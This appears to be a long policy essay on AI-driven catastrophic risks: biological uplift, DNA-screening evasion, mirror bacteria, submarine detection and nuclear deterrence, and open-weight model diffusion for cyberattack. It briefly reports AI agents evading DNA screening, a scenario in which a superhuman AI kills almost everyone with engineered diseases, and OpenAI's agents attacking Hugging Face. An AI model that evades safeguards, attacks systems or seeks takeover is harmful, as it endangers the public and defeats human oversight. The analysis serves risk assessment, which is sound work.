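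AI clearly helps more with written and computer-based work than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus. AISI also said that beginners could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, which fits poorly with Hong and colleagues' results.

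Beginners using AI often do worse than the AI would alone. On one set of virology troubleshooting questions, experts averaged 22 per cent, beginners with AI scored 28 per cent, and the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 per cent, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Uplift could therefore grow even if models don't improve, as people learn to use them or hand over more of the work.

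Something similar has already happened in cybersecurity. RAND found little uplift in an earlier study that gave people AI help with hacking tasks. Agents later put such skills within reach of novices. But an agent can carry out an entire cyberattack, whereas in biology someone still has to handle the cells or pay for a laboratory with robots.

It is hard to measure how fast AI is improving at biology, and nobody has an equivalent of the doubling times estimated for cyberattack. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. SecureBio later tested an unreleased OpenAI model that outscored every expert who had taken the test. Once a model has passed all the experts, comparing it with them reveals little about further progress. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026)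 finds that many biology tests are no longer informative, although models have recently gained most on the difficult tasks that seem most relevant to real risks.

No one appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), released in November, describes a trial in which 20 beginners planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either a new model called Beam or an existing one, Kimi K3. The report concludes that neither model gives beginners material help. The trial was too small to establish this. One outlier also strongly affected the results, and no one tested the plans.

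A large uplift for beginners need not raise the danger by as much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of an outbreak caused by humans would be twice as high. That seems plausible, since attackers need more than skill and most accidents happen to people who are already skilled.

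### How Anthropic rates its own models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons.

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic gave the same ratings to Claude Opus 5 in July and to Mythos 5.1 in September, and acknowledged "some uncertainty" about the September decision.

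In these self-assessments, Anthropic sets the thresholds, chooses the tests and decides whether its own product has crossed a threshold. It would presumably face costly restrictions if it decided that one had. The admission about Mythos 5 is more credible because it went against the company's commercial interest.

Anthropic has also changed the definition of CB-2. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies, compares the two versions in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The older wording covered assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the newer one, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the newer standard looks harder to meet, so a model that falls below it might have crossed the old one.

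Outsiders can check little of this. In a review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR notes that Anthropic depends heavily on tests that need human participants or graders, and that it last introduced an automated CB-2 test in May. Safeguards can fail too. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filters for bioweapon requests were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months.

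Anthropic has some evidence that trained scientists want this kind of help. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, the company said in September that it had blocked several scientists who were using Claude for research that could support biological weapons. One wanted to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible, apparently for a military research body. Anthropic could not always tell weapons work from vaccine research. It said its older models were too weak to give a skilled user much help with dangerous research, but that its newer ones were not.

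Skilled users may be the more important group, since they start much closer to a working weapon. But no public trial has measured how much AI helps experts in a laboratory. The trial author writing for METR expects such studies to be substantially harder, because it is difficult to recruit expert teams and to define success at new research.

### AI-designed genomes and the screening of DNA orders

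AI has already designed new viruses. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute trained models on large collections of DNA, then on a small virus called phi X174 and thousands of its relatives. They made and tested 285 of the designs, and 16 worked, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*. Some multiplied faster than the natural virus. One contained a protein from a more distant relative, a change that human engineers had tried and failed to make work.

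These viruses infect only bacteria and could be useful in medicine. Their genomes are tiny, about 5,400 DNA letters long, and the successful designs closely resemble natural ones. The experiment shows that AI can design a working viral genome, which is necessary but far from sufficient for designing a new human disease. Nobody can tell from a sequence alone how well a virus would spread between people. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (May 2026) describes recent progress in biological AI tools as steady and incremental.

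Someone with a harmful design on a computer still has to obtain the DNA, usually from a company that makes it to order. Many of these companies screen orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences. AI makes screening harder because it can propose proteins that might have the same effect with a different sequence. A team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* in October 2025 that some screening programs missed many redesigned versions of harmful proteins. The team told the software makers about the problem before publishing, and updated programs caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The team did not make the proteins, so it is unclear how many of the designs were dangerous.

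Defenders could fix most of that gap with a software update, but an update doesn't help if a seller doesn't screen its orders. NTI reports that the first serious bipartisan bill to make screening mandatory in the United States came only in 2026. Meanwhile, AI is getting better at the tasks an attacker would need to do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AI agents have outperformed the median expert in tests of DNA design and of evading screening.

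### A warning before mirror bacteria exist

Scientists identified the danger of mirror bacteria before anyone could create them. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Roberts's *Mirror Microbes* explains that life on Earth uses only one form of each, with right-handed DNA and left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell with all of these molecules reversed.

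In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that no one should create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe. Some of the scientists had previously worked towards creating mirror life. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises the group's main concern, that mirror bacteria could evade immune defences and cause disease in people, animals and plants.

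Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and a reversed molecule may fit a receptor as poorly as a left hand fits a right glove. To produce a strong response, the body also has to cut a microbe's proteins into pieces, and the enzymes that do this might not work on reversed proteins. Many existing drugs could fail for the same reason. Outside the body, the viruses and other microbes that normally limit bacterial populations might be unable to attack mirror bacteria. If all of these defences failed, mirror bacteria might spread through whole ecosystems.

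It is uncertain how dangerous mirror bacteria would be. They would find fewer nutrients they could use, though The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* notes that a lack of predators might make up for this. British government science advisers say the bacteria's reversed molecules could also make it harder for them to infect ordinary cells. Experiments on separate mirror molecules can answer some of these questions, but a full test would require the living bacteria.

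The scientists behind the warning thought mirror bacteria might become feasible in over a decade, according to IFLScience. The Congressional Research Service (2025) also describes substantial technical barriers and a need for large investments. But BBC Science Focus reports that the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, since laboratories had already built several of the necessary parts.

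Much of this progress comes from people with no interest in mirror bacteria. Drug developers want mirror proteins because they seem to last longer in the body, and other biologists are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. A ban on creating mirror bacteria would allow both kinds of work to continue, so the last step towards creating them would keep getting easier.

AI could speed up the creation of mirror bacteria, but perhaps not by much before AGI. The growth rates discussed earlier suggest that AI will add at most about a year of general technical progress by then. If so, a project ten years away would still be about nine years away, unless AI becomes strong in biology much sooner than in other fields. If AGI arrives within the next several years, mirror bacteria will probably come after it.

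In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, worth nearly $4 million in total, for work towards mirror cells. Scientists have responded quickly to the warning about mirror bacteria. The Biologist reports that the scientists who issued it no longer believe any researchers are actively pursuing such bacteria. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, through which they now organise meetings on the risks, asked the National Academies to hold a workshop on the subject. Further conferences took place in Paris and Manchester, and in Singapore in September 2026.

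The authors want work on mirror molecules for medicines to continue, and also research into the risks, provided it doesn't bring anyone closer to making the bacteria. They also want governments to consider rules for the technologies that would come just before a mirror cell. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that the United States must involve China, and that secrecy would be infeasible and destabilising because the materials and skills exist around the world.

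This is encouraging evidence that a field can stop before it reaches a dangerous invention, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Few people were working on mirror bacteria, the benefits were limited, and nobody could expect to control the result. The restraint is also voluntary and has lasted only two years. If it breaks down, defence may never catch up. Slides presented to the National Academies describe countermeasures as feasible but probably insufficient to prevent widespread harm. For now, even detection is at an early stage. Nield's *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* describes a proposal to identify mirror organisms by how they twist light, but its inventors have not yet tested it.

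### How long biological defences take

For ordinary pathogens, defenders have better options, and AI could improve some of them. Vaccine design is already fast. Moderna settled on its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the genome, then spent most of the following year on trials and manufacturing. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved almost no time. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, aims to have a vaccine ready for approval within 100 days of identifying a new threat. That would be a great improvement, but the outbreak described above, with 100 cases doubling every three days, would reach 100 million cases in 60 days.

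Distributing vaccines takes longer still. At the end of 2021, almost two years after scientists published the SARS-CoV-2 genome, about half the world's population had completed a first course of vaccination. In the poorest countries, fewer than one person in ten had received a dose.

Governments can gain time by finding an outbreak early. Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in samples from sewage or travellers, which lets them detect a pathogen nobody was looking for. Suppose the number of people who have caught a disease doubles every three days. A system that detects the disease when one person in 100,000 has caught it, instead of one in 1,000, gives about 20 days of extra warning. AI could help pick out suspicious sequences, but a country also needs people to collect the samples and a government willing to act on an alarm.

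Cleaner air reduces transmission even if nobody has identified the disease. Ventilation and filters remove airborne particles, and ultraviolet lamps can inactivate microbes. The equipment exists, so most of the delay comes from buying it and installing it in millions of buildings.

The times below are rough, and assume that governments make a serious effort but do not treat the work as a wartime emergency.

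| Defence | When the technology is ready | Time to protect most people |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | now | months for a software update, years for laws that cover every seller |
| Sequencing of sewage and travellers | now | a few years for a national network, which only gives warning |
| Portable air filters | now | months, if factories or stockpiles can supply them |
| Better ventilation and ultraviolet lamps | mostly now | 10 to 20 years at the normal pace of building upgrades |
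| Vaccine for a new disease | about 11 months for Covid-19, with a target of 100 days | at least another year |

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and advocates speeding up defensive technology, is more optimistic. In July 2025 he replied to *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In its darker ending, a superhuman AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with engineered diseases that spread unnoticed. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the attacker almost godlike technology while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are. He argues that if AI can cure cancer and ageing by 2029, as the scenario supposes, people should also have much better protection against disease.

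He suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, immediate testing and isolation another threefold, and a general boost to people's immune defences a further 1.5-fold. Together these would reduce transmission 18-fold, enough to stop even measles. He doubts that a disease could infect the whole world unnoticed if there were also constant sequencing.

The objection to *AI 2027* is a good one, since the scenario needs an explanation of why defence would lag so far behind. But Buterin's factors are rough guesses, and their combined effect depends on how widely people adopt the measures. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others, and that all three measures work as well as he estimates where people have them but do nothing elsewhere. To stop the outbreak growing, they would have to cover about 71 per cent of the situations in which the disease spreads. For a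 disease as contagious as measles, with 15 new infections per case, the figure is about 99 per cent.

Buterin accepts that some of his defences would be unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world, but he relies on the scenario's assumption that AI will transform what people can build within a few years. That is a fair reply to a scenario about superhuman AI, but it is less reassuring about the years before AGI. In those years, AI may help a skilled scientist design a pathogen while air filters are still being installed at today's pace. Governments can reduce that gap by starting early, because filters can be installed without knowing which pathogen will come. Filters would catch a mirror bacterium as easily as an ordinary one, but they wouldn't stop mirror bacteria from spreading through soil and water.

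## Submarine detection and nuclear deterrence

Better submarine detection would be dangerous because it could weaken nuclear deterrence, which has helped to prevent nuclear war. Unlike cyberattacks and pathogens, it would not harm anyone directly.

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike forces, which are enough weapons to devastate an attacker even after a surprise attack. A country with such a force can also wait in a crisis instead of launching its missiles on a warning that might be false.

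One missile submarine can carry dozens of warheads and launch them from underwater at targets thousands of miles away. According to *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025), American submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean to hide in. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect, so they stay closer to home, where mines, aircraft and other ships can protect them. Submarines can be hard to notice even at very close range. In 2009, a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

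### OpenAI's example

The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 researchers would have made a century's worth of progress, reaching a level that would otherwise have taken until 2130. The last of the twelve Columbia-class missile submarines that the United States plans to build would not yet have made its first deployment, but the science would already be fifty years ahead of what planners expected for the end of that submarine's life. These figures imply that it would retire around 2080, after roughly forty years of service.

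The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The table shows when sensing would reach the level otherwise expected in 2080 if the faster pace began in 2030 and stayed constant. The two middle rows use the growth model discussed earlier.

| Pace of progress from 2030 | Year in which sensing reaches the 2080 level |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2080 |
| 7 per cent faster (AI effort is a tenth of human effort) | 2077 |
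| 68 per cent faster (AI effort equals human effort) | 2060 |
| Ten times as fast | 2035 |

A tenfold speed-up would therefore probably come only after AGI, unless AI becomes strong in this field unusually early. But submarines last so long that, even with the 68 per cent speed-up, the science of 2080 would arrive midway through the last submarine's life.

Pruet and colleagues don't predict that any of this will happen, and they say the technical uncertainties are currently too large for quantitative estimates. OpenAI also develops the technology whose importance the paper describes, and the paper recommends a substantial role for AI companies in studying the problem. That is a reason to treat the example as an illustration of how slowly navies replace submarines rather than as evidence about how fast sensing will improve.

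### How AI might help to find a submarine

Navies find submarines mainly by sound. Passive sonar picks up noise from machinery and propellers, while active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo. The pulse usually reveals the searcher at a much greater distance than the searcher can detect a submarine, so the submarine has time to move away.

Pruet and colleagues describe three other ways AI could help detect submarines. A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and AI might get better at separating that distortion from background noise. AI might also discover better superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. Superconducting sensors can measure extremely weak magnetic fields, but today's must be kept very cold, so scattering large numbers of them through the ocean is impractical. A material that worked at higher temperatures would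 make this easier, though nobody has confirmed such a discovery using AI. Finally, AI could combine several kinds of signal that are each too weak to be convincing alone.

Distance severely limits magnetic sensing. A submarine's distortion of the Earth's magnetic field shrinks roughly with the cube of the distance, so a sensor has to be 1,000 times as sensitive to work ten times as far away. That improvement would extend a sensor's range from 500 metres to 5 kilometres, letting it cover about 80 square kilometres. Covering 20 million square kilometres would still take about 250,000 of these sensors, even ignoring the ocean's depth.

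Greater sensitivity may not even add that much range, because waves, rocks and solar activity also disturb the magnetic field, and a better instrument picks up those disturbances too. *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, by MIT researcher Eli Sanchez, reviews quantum sensors, which use the behaviour of atoms to make very precise measurements. It concludes that they don't address the problems that currently limit detection of SSBNs (nuclear-powered missile submarines).

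Combining signals looks more promising because it could reduce false alarms. Stefanick explains that searching a large area may involve millions of decisions an hour about whether a sensor has detected a submarine or only noise. At a million decisions an hour, a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would produce 100 false alarms an hour. Searchers can make the system less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but then they miss real submarines.

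Requiring a second type of sensor to agree with the first would cut false alarms to about one every four days, if the second had the same error rate and made independent mistakes. But both sensors have to be within range of the submarine. A magnetic sensor with a range of 5 kilometres can't confirm a faint sound from 50 kilometres away.

### Lieber and Press on accuracy and sensing

Concern about second-strike forces predates the recent progress in AI. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is making nuclear arsenals in general easier to destroy. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities.

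Countries have protected their nuclear weapons by hardening (putting missiles in concrete and steel silos) and by concealment (keeping weapons hidden or on the move). Concealment has been cheaper, according to the online essay *AI and ISR*. Lieber and Press think that more accurate weapons have undermined hardening and better sensors have undermined concealment.

The effect of accuracy on silos is easy to calculate. If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within a distance r, and half of all warheads land within a distance m of their target, the chance of success is

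1 − 0.5^((r/m)²).

When r and m are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. Halving the typical miss distance raises it to about 94 per cent. With two warheads aimed at each of 100 silos, the same improvement cuts the expected number of surviving silos from 25 to fewer than one, assuming no warhead malfunctions.

Accuracy is no use against a submarine whose position is unknown, so for submarines the argument depends entirely on sensing. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, object that Lieber and Press provide no technically valid basis for thinking that American missile submarines have become more vulnerable. Lieber and Press have a much better case about silos, but the gap on submarines is serious because the United States keeps a larger share of its warheads on them than Russia or China does.

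They conclude that the United States should improve its ability to destroy enemy arsenals and avoid shrinking its own. That could make sense for a country that expects arsenals to become more vulnerable anyway, but it would give its rivals more reason to fear a first strike.

### What recent assessments find

Some forecasts for submarines are alarming. *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020), a summary of an Australian National University study, looks 30 years ahead and concludes that the advantages of missile submarines are "likely to evaporate". A September 2025 article from City St George's, University of London, suggests that the oceans may become transparent to sensors by the 2030s.

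Two recent technical studies are much more sceptical. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. He thinks that, of the technologies he examined, only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and he expects the gains to be gradual. Detection by satellite or laser would need advances far beyond what is plausible in the foreseeable future. Sanchez worked from unclassified research, so he could have missed a secret breakthrough. Stefanick expects all three countries' fleets to provide reliable second-strike forces for at least another 20 years.

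These forecasts presumably assume roughly the present pace of research. At ten times that pace, 20 years of research would take two. But if ocean noise limits how well submarines can be detected, faster research would mostly bring navies to that limit sooner.

Finabel (2026), a research centre for European armies, judges that states still cannot counter submarines effectively. Stefanick thinks the range of passive sonar has been shrinking, because better signal processing has not made up for quieter submarines. Nobody appears to have published a doubling time for submarine detection like those for cyberattack.

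China has one of the most ambitious projects to make submarines easier to detect. *China's Undersea Strategy*, testimony to a US congressional commission (Horowitz, 2026), describes a planned network called Transparent Ocean, which would use AI to combine data from satellites and from sensors on the seabed, buoys, ships and aircraft. In February 2026 the project was still in research and prototyping. Chinese researchers had tested a quantum magnetic sensor on a drone, but Horowitz notes that tracking submarines with such sensors would take a huge network even in the Taiwan Strait or the South China Sea. DW reports that one Chinese team wants its detection network to learn from submarines' attempts to evade it.

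Horowitz thinks AI is unlikely to make the oceans transparent, because communicating underwater is difficult, but he sees the project as a clear threat to American undersea superiority over time. Attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, face much of that threat because they might have to enter the waters around Taiwan in a war. American missile submarines can stay thousands of kilometres away, so China could succeed in detecting submarines near its own coast without endangering the US second-strike force.

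Very few states could afford a detection network that covers whole oceans, and a terrorist group would have no use for one. The spread of this technology therefore matters much less than the spread of cyberattack tools or biological weapons.

### Why finding most of the submarines isn't enough

To disarm a country, an attacker has to destroy nearly all its nuclear weapons at about the same time. If ten missile submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of sinking each one, the chance of sinking all ten is only about 35 per cent. Even at 99 per cent each, there is about a one in ten chance that at least one survives.

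Small fleets are more exposed. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and may have only one on patrol, so an attacker with a 90 per cent chance of sinking it would have nearly a 90 per cent chance of disarming Britain. The attacker would still have to consider possible retaliation by Britain's allies.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues more broadly that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear-armed states. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. A rival that became far richer through AI would face the same danger. Fearon uses "AGI" for everything from today's AI to superintelligence, so if he is right, his conclusion should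 also hold before human-level AI arrives.

Much of Fearon's case rests on complexity. A successful first strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right, against submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at once. Nobody could rehearse it under real conditions, so he doubts that even a very capable AI could estimate the odds reliably. This argument is hard to rebut, since better sensors would not make a rehearsal possible. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney similarly expects that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a whole arsenal and might leave dozens of warheads usable.

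The threatened country would also respond, perhaps by deploying decoys or moving its submarines to places enemy ships can't reach, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. Fearon suggests that it could even hide nuclear weapons in the enemy's country. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried that American defences might one day stop its missiles.

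Some of these measures would themselves be dangerous. A bomb hidden in an enemy city would leave almost no time to correct a mistake, and thieves might find it. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore a second-strike capability could bring new risks as well as costs. He thinks a planned surprise attack is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

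Better sensing could make a crisis more dangerous long before it made a first strike practical, because an attacker would want to be almost certain of success, while a defender may be alarmed by a much smaller risk. A government that sees even a 10 per cent chance of losing its submarines might build more weapons or prepare to launch them on warning. Two other contributors to the RAND collection, Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage, warn that leaders may also act on exaggerated beliefs about a rival's technology.

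### An early discovery and an early force

If AI speeds up research on submarine detection, a working detection network may not be ready sooner by the same factor, because it still has to be built and put in place. Suppose a good enough sensor would take 20 years to develop at the ordinary pace, and building and placing the network would take another 15. If AI made the research ten times as fast but did not speed up construction, the total would fall by about half, from 35 years to 17.

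Fifteen years may be optimistic. At 10,000 sensors a year, a navy would need 25 years to install the 250,000 in the earlier example. It would also have to supply them with power, collect their data and keep weapons close enough to attack each submarine before it moved. If AGI comes within the next decade or so, a network that can track missile submarines across the open ocean will probably not exist by then, even if the discovery it depends on has been made.

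Unusually, much of the defence against such a large sensor network could be in place before the network became a threat. The project would be hard to hide, so the other side could start on countermeasures while it was still being built. New patrol routes or decoys might take months or a few years, though a new class of submarine takes decades. Stefanick also points out that sensors are easier to install and maintain near home. He expects navies to use them to protect their own missile submarines from hunters before they can use them effectively against distant fleets.

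Software could go from discovery to use much faster. A navy might install a better sonar algorithm on its existing ships within months, and its rivals might not notice. Sanchez also finds only this route promising, although he expects modest gains from it. If he is right, the improvement would not make a first strike possible, but a rival that couldn't measure the improvement might still fear a first strike.

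## Open-weight models and the spread of offensive capability

AI models can spread much further than ocean-wide networks for tracking submarines, which only a few states could ever build. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters (its weights), anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify a copy, and the developer can't recall the copies. This matters for the years before AGI because a capability that is fairly safe when five companies have it may not be safe when 100,000 people do.

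A capability can also spread without anyone publishing a model's weights. Chips get cheaper and algorithms more efficient, so smaller companies can eventually train a similar model. Spies or criminals may steal a leading model's weights. Developers also sell access over the internet, but they can monitor and ban those users.

### Why leaders stay ahead while others catch up

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model what happens as training gets cheaper. They write a model's performance as

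performance = f_a(f_h(investment)).

Here f_h gives the amount of computation that a sum of money buys, and f_a gives the performance that this computation produces. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a, so each year a given level of performance costs less and a given budget buys better performance. Pilz and colleagues call the first of these the access effect and the second the performance effect.

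A company with a huge budget reaches a new capability first. Smaller companies reach it later, and eventually individuals do too, but by then the leader has something better.

Suppose the first model with some dangerous capability costs $100 million to train. If the cost falls threefold a year, someone with $1 million has to wait about four years to train an equivalent, and someone with $10,000 has to wait about eight. If it falls tenfold a year, the waits are two and four years. Faster progress therefore gives the leader less time as the only one with each capability, even though its budget is still 100 or 10,000 times as large.

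This order has exceptions. DeepMind trained AlphaFold with about a thousandth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-3, so a small laboratory might be the first to build a dangerous specialised tool for biology. Leaders also lose their advantage when performance on a task nears its maximum. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, which left the leaders little room to improve while everyone else caught up.

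When a developer publishes a model's weights, users no longer need to pay for training, and the number of people with its capabilities can jump from a few to many thousands within days. Theft avoids the lag between frontier and open-weight models, but a state that stole a model would probably keep it secret, which would add one actor instead of thousands.

### How far open models are behind

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones, on average, since January. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is generous to open models, which count as having caught up if they score higher in just 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. If they must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months.

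Open models may lag the best closed models by even more than six months. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests. The leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from July 2026, measured cyber skills directly and found a lag of four to seven months for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short security tasks, they matched closed models released four and five months before them. On The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best cyber models of its time, so V4-Pro's lag on this test must be longer than seven months.

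Later measurements from Epoch AI also give longer lags. *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built furniture. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on an index of cyber skills.

| Date | Source | Skills tested | Lag of open models |
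|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | general, 2023 to 2025 | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | general, since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| July 2026 | AISI | short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | simulated network attack | almost 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | visual reasoning | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | cyber | 6 to 7 months |

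It is unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI sees it narrowing in cyber, since it had earlier measured six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch's general estimate, however, rose slightly. AISI also warned that its July figures are not a prediction of whether open models will reproduce the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 probably hasn't done so, because Z.ai announced it in August, and a lag of six to seven months puts it level with closed models from January or February.

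Other evaluations also show a substantial gap between open and closed models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint test by CAISI and AISI, but The Decoder reports that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

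A November 2026 test gives a different impression. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that the evaluation company Vals had models attack two simulated corporate networks. An open DeepSeek model achieved 73 per cent of the objectives, compared with 81 per cent for GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved users. We can't convert this gap into months of lag without knowing when a closed model first reached 73 per cent. The gap was larger in the harder scenario, where the models had to go through one company's network to reach another's. DeepSeek's model achieved 21 of 31 objectives in that scenario, and OpenAI's achieved 27.

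Meanwhile, closed models have kept improving. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's general index. That is about 15 points above the best model in Epoch's May data. At that time, the average gap between open and closed models was only 8 points. Epoch had not published a newer general estimate of the lag by the end of October.

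As of December 2026, half a year still seems a reasonable guess for how far open models lag behind the best closed models in cyber capability. If so, open models would match GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, in about March 2027. This fits the NCSC's forecast of some time in 2027.

### How fast a given capability gets cheaper

Estimates of the fall in price differ much more than estimates of the lag. Pilz and colleagues cite a study in which the computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by 97.7 per cent between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. A later analysis that ran to 2022 found that the computation needed halved every nine months, or fell 2.5-fold a year. The performance per dollar of AI chips also doubled about every two years, so the later estimate implies that the cost of training fell about 3.6-fold a year. Actual prices fell at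 a similar rate. Training a classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of almost fourfold a year.

The computation needed to reach a given level of capability appears to have fallen faster for language models recently. According to Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 11 times as much computation as the Chinese company Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which was released less than six months later. The two models score within two points of each other on Epoch's index. But Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and developers can save computation by training on the output of a stronger model (distillation). A developer that relies on distillation may catch up with less computation but be unable to go further alone.

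Someone who downloads a model pays only to run it. MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed this cost falls about tenfold a year for a given ability, but AISI's two comparisons gave very different results. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, four months newer, cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro, five months newer, cost $0.28, about 45 times less. Both comparisons use advertised prices, which also depend on each company's profit margin.

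In the Vals test, an attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model. Even the higher price would not deter a criminal gang, so exactly how fast prices fall may no longer matter much for cyberattacks. It matters more for capabilities that are still expensive, and for how many attacks someone can afford to try.

### When better models can protect everyone else

The leaders' models can protect other people if defenders use them to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models. Anthropic tried this with Project Glasswing, which gave 13 large American firms access to its Mythos Preview model in April 2026. A paper summarised in Mediafax compares them with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not get access. It estimates that each of the 13 disclosed about 36 more flaws a month because of the model, on a base of 29. When the comparison is with 26 large firms outside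 China, the gain is only about 40 per cent. Anthropic also chose the participants, so they may have been about to improve anyway. Even the smaller gain would give defenders a useful head start, provided that users install the fixes.

A six-month lead over open models gives closed models only a modest advantage in ability. If the length of cyber task that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a closed model can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as those an open model six months behind can handle. The gap also shrinks if both models approach a ceiling in ability. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even then, leading developers could still defend by running many more copies of their models, since they own far more chips.

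In some fields, even a much better model may not be enough for defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that can't find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. In other fields, the obstacle may be legal or political. An AI that protects a power grid might need access to sensitive systems and permission to act without human approval, which would create new risks.

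Restricting the best models also leaves many defenders without them. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

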